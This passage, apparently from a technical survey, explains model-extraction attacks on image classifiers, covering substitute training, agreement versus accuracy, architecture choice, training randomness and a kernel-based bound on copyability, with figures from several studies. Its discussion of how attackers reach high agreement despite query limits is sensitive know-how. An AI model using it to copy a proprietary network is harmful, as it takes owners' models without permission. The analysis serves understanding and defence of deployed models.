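An attacker can get agreement up to roughly the target's accuracy by learning the task. To go further, it has to learn the target's mistakes, and for the shopping network that took between 100,000 and a million queries. Agreement reached 96.2 percent, although the network was only 65.1 percent accurate. This is a clear exception to the view of Oliynyk and colleagues, who describe the target's accuracy as a limit on agreement. Their own results mostly fit that limit, but one of their copies slightly exceeded it, agreeing with its target on 91.95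 percent of photographs when the target was right on 91.76 percent.

This is also why a worst-case lower bound doesn't guarantee that an owner's network is hard to steal. Suppose an owner reads that some networks of a certain size need billions of queries, and limits each customer to 10,000. The theorem concerns the hardest network in the class, such as a needle network, while the owner's network was trained on a task that the attacker can study independently. The limit restricts what the attacker learns from the interface, but not what the attacker learns from public photographs and pretrained weights.

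### A copy of the wrong shape

Unlike most learners in the theory, a substitute attacker may pick a hypothesis class that doesn't contain the target. Even the best weights then leave the copy with some error that extra queries can't remove.

Using a different architecture from the target's sometimes hardly matters. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-34 target reached 93.4 percent agreement with it, and ResNet-34 copies 93.5 percent. With 1,000 labels, the smaller copy did better, with 82.5 percent agreement against 78.7 percent. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data, without trying to match the target's size.

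The choice of architecture mattered more in Raj and Varma's test on indoor scenes. A ResNet-34 copy reached 25.4 percent agreement with a ViT-B/16 target, while a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.8 percent. The two copies also started from different pretrained features, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from what each architecture can represent.

### Training that doesn't settle on one answer

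Attackers who train a substitute network have far fewer labels than the theory requires, so many networks fit those labels but differ on new inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produces one of these networks, and which one depends partly on chance.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much randomness in training matters. The target classified small images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset with about 90 percent accuracy, and the attacker knew exactly how the owner had trained it. The researchers controlled two sources of randomness, the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained ten copies for each combination and measured agreement on three kinds of input.

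| Inputs | Both sources differ from the target's | Both sources match the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even when both sources matched, small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic made training produce a different network. Matching the sources barely helped on test images.

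Disagreement among copies limits how closely an attack can copy the target. If two copies trained on the same labels disagree on 6.6 percent of test images, at most one of them can match the target on each of those images, so their average agreement with the target is at most 96.7 percent. Jagielski and colleagues put the practical limit lower, at about 93.4 percent for this task, and conclude that learning-based attacks are poorly suited to making near-exact copies.

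The figure isn't a general limit on agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8 percent agreement with a pretrained ResNet-34 that classified 97.1 percent of photographs correctly, and the attack on the shopping network reached 96.2 percent. An attacker can also use disagreement to choose better queries. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, active learning raised agreement from 73.4 to 78.6 percent with 10,000 generated pictures, though with fewer queries it sometimes made copies of the other targets worse.

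Weight recovery avoids the problem, but it has taken billions of queries even for small networks. No published attack has recovered near-exact weights with as few queries as substitute training uses.

### A bound for the network the owner actually has

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, tried to bring theory closer to practice with a bound that depends on the particular target instead of the worst network in its class. They used the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes very wide networks. Training changes each weight of such a network so little that its output is almost a linear function of the changes:

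f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δ·g(x).

Here f₀ is the network before training, Δ is the list of weight changes, and g(x) lists how strongly the output at x responds to each weight. The network then behaves like a kernel machine that measures the similarity of two inputs by g(x)·g(x′).

An attacker who knows the starting weights and sees numeric outputs gets linear equations in Δ from each answer, much as in the attack on linear regression. The attacker can solve them for the part of Δ that lies in the directions g(x) of the queried inputs, and more queries cover more directions.

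From this, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the disagreement between copy and target after the attacker has queried all N training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement is at most

A + (4cR/(γN))·√T + 3·√(ln(2M/δ)/(2N)).

- A is the share of training inputs on which the copy prefers the target's label to every other by a margin of γ or less.
- c is the number of classes, and T is the sum of the kernel's values for each training input paired with itself.
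- R measures how far training moved the target, in the directions that the training inputs reveal. Zhang and colleagues call it *model recovery complexity*.
- M is a whole number, at least 1, that depends on γ.

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the last term is at least 1.8 percent, so the theorem can't guarantee agreement above 98.2 percent even if the other terms are zero.

The bound also assumes that the attacker has far more than label-only access. The attacker has the target's full outputs, all of its training inputs, its architecture and its starting weights. The bound further assumes that the network is very wide. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the bound directly is impractical, because the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 would take more than 1,000 hours to compute on a graphics processor. They report no value of the bound to compare with an actual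 attack.

Instead they use R as a score for ranking networks by how easy they are to copy. They estimate it from 400 training images, calculate the kernel after training instead of before, and adjust the matrix when it lacks the properties the theory requires. The score is therefore only loosely connected to the theorem.

They tested the score on pairs of networks drawn from 16 architectures and five datasets, by predicting which network in each pair an attack would copy more closely. For two networks of the same family, predictions based on the score were right 88.9 percent of the time, while predictions based on the target's accuracy were right only 53.7 percent of the time. For networks from different families, the figures were 55.4 percent for the score and 89.8 percent for accuracy. Over all pairs, predictions based on accuracy alone were right 85.0 percent of the time, and adding the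 score raised this to 89.6 percent.

When the attacker saw only labels, the score alone was right on 51.7 percent of all pairs, which is close to chance. Accuracy alone was right on 91.7 percent, and the two combined were right on 92.1 percent. Within families, adding the score raised the figure from 72.2 to 79.6 percent. For label-only access, then, most of the predictive power comes from accuracy, which any owner can measure without the theory.

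Zhang and colleagues intended their attacker to represent the greatest possible risk, but its copies of three ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 80 to 81 percent agreement with the originals. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 labels and no probabilities, and their copies reached at least 90 percent agreement on each of three CIFAR-10 targets, even when trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the targets were different networks, but an owner who took 81 percent as the worst case would have underestimated how closely an attacker can copy a network using only labels.
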